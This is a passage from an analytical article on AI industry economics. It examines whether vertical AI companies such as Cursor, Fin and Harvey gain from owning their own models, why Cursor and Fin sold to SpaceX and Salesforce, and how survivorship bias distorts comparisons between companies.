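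An add-on made mostly of written instructions doesn't explain losses on that scale, so investors were probably reacting to what it implied for software companies' revenue. Many of these companies charge per user, so even those with their own specialised model would lose revenue if AI agents let a law firm or bank do the same work with fewer people.

Three weeks later, Anthropic announced that its office agent would work with products from several of the companies whose shares had fallen. Thomson Reuters shares rose about 11 percent in a day. The company owns a large archive of court decisions and legal commentary, which a general model needs in order to cite cases reliably, so Anthropic had a reason to treat it as a supplier.

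Private investors seem to have worried less. In March 2026 Harvey raised money at an $11 billion valuation, up 38 percent from December, even though the legal add-on competed more directly with Harvey than with a database publisher. The new investors had seen Harvey's accounts, so their judgement is better evidence about Harvey than the February fall. But they were counting on future growth, and neither the valuation nor the February fall shows whether law firms will still pay for a separate legal product once general agents improve.

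### Why Cursor and Fin sold

One explanation is that the buyers wanted the models and the people who made them. SpaceX was willing to pay Cursor $10 billion for joint work even if it didn't buy the company. Granda says SpaceX was paying for Cursor's model, user data and distribution. He reads the deal as an admission that xAI, the AI business SpaceX had absorbed in February, was well behind the leading laboratories. If he is right, Cursor had something that SpaceX could not easily build itself, even with one of the world's largest collections of chips. Salesforce mentioned Apex near the top of its announcement and described it as better than the leading frontier models. Its decision to place Fin in AI Labs also suggests that it intends to use Fin's researchers on more than Fin's own product.

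SpaceX exercised its option to buy Cursor in June, before the July release of Grok 4.5, the first model the two companies announced as a joint effort. Granda had expected SpaceX to buy Cursor only if they could train a coding model to rival Claude Code and Codex. SpaceX may have seen promising internal results by June. But it may also have wanted Cursor's customers and developers however well the model performed, especially while it could pay with highly priced shares.

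The other explanation is that the companies could not have kept up alone, and the evidence for this is stronger in Cursor's case. The Decoder's article on the deal suggests that growing competition from Cursor's own suppliers made a rich owner more attractive. Cursor said it joined SpaceX partly for access to computing power. The funding round it was negotiating would have raised about $2 billion, whereas SpaceX's capital spending was $19.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, though only part of that went on AI. Composer had made Cursor's ordinary coding work cheaper, but Cursor needed far more computing power to train a rival to Anthropic's best models.

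A company in distress would probably have accepted a lower price, though. Cursor had investors ready to value it at more than $50 billion, and its gross margin had just turned positive. It could almost certainly have continued independently for some years as a large company, selling other companies' models and using its own for easier work. It probably could not have built a general frontier model, but the argument for vertical integration requires only that a company can remain independent without one.

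McCabe said he sold Fin to get wider distribution. In June he said that Salesforce could deploy Fin's technology far faster than the company could alone, and in September he described the main benefit as reaching many more businesses. Executives often say this when they sell, but here it fits the facts, because Salesforce already sells to a huge number of businesses with customer-service teams. His explanation seems at odds with the idea that the companies with the best models will win in each field, because a decisive advantage from Apex should have brought Fin many customers without Salesforce's help. However, Apex had been in service for less than three months when the deal was announced, so it had little time to affect sales.

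Companies without their own models have also been acquired. In 2023 Thomson Reuters bought Casetext, whose legal assistant ran on GPT-4, for $650 million. In 2025 the call-centre software company NiCE bought Cognigy, a customer-service company whose agents could use several providers' models, for $955 million. Startups often sell to larger companies that already have customers, so these two sales alone are weak evidence of whether vertical integration works.

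### What owning a model added

Cursor and Fin had large revenues before their own models could have contributed much. Cursor released its first Composer model on 29 October 2025 and reached $1 billion in annualised revenue within weeks, so nearly all of that growth must have come while it relied on rented models. Fin's agent was close to $100 million in ARR in the same month that Apex took over most of its English conversations.

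Revenue after the switch is harder to interpret. Cursor's sales doubled between November 2025 and February 2026, but Claude Code's rose about two and a half times, so market growth could explain all of Cursor's increase. Fin has published no comparable figure since launching Apex. Apex's lead of two percentage points over a resolution rate of about 71 percent means 2.8 percent more resolutions, and because Fin charges per resolution, the agent's revenue would rise by the same proportion. Apex would have to lower costs substantially or win many new customers to have a much larger financial effect.

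The clearest benefit is Cursor's lower costs, but Composer arrived at the same time as cheaper outside models and more business customers, so it is hard to tell how much of the benefit came from Composer. Cursor could have measured this by randomly assigning similar customers different default models and comparing each group's costs and renewal rates, but it has not published such a test.

Early entry and distribution explain more of how these companies have fared. Ding argues that Cursor was the first AI application to sell seriously to the largest American companies, and that it built its sales teams while Cognition was still mainly a research group. He calls this lead real and durable. Fin started with the customers Intercom had gained since 2011. Harvey used GPT-4 before its public release, when few law firms had seen anything like it. Capital also matters because it lets a company sell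 below cost while it builds a customer base, as Cursor did with individual developers.

Granda thinks Cursor's strongest protection was that users could choose whichever company's model worked best. He worried that SpaceX would push them towards Grok. So far SpaceX has not, and Grok Build still offers rivals' models. If he is right about why people chose Cursor, access to other companies' models helped to sell the product, even though Cursor's own model helped to pay for it.

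Failed companies rarely appear in these comparisons. Suppose 40 vertical companies train their own models and four succeed, while ten rent models and four succeed. A list of successful companies would show four of each, although those that rented succeeded four times as often. Nobody has published a count of how many vertical companies tried each approach, so the actual success rates are unknown.

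Some failures are public. Kite, an early coding assistant, trained its own models and had about half a million monthly users, but it closed in 2022. Its founder wrote that individual developers don't pay for tools and that building a reliable code-writing product might cost more than $100 million. Windsurf released its own coding models in May 2025, two months before its leaders left for Google and Cognition bought the rest of the company. Robin AI, a British company that reviewed legal contracts and relied partly on Claude, failed to raise the money it needed in 2025 and sold part of its business. Neither owning a model nor choosing a promising field was enough, since Kite and Windsurf had their own models and Robin AI worked in the same field as Harvey.
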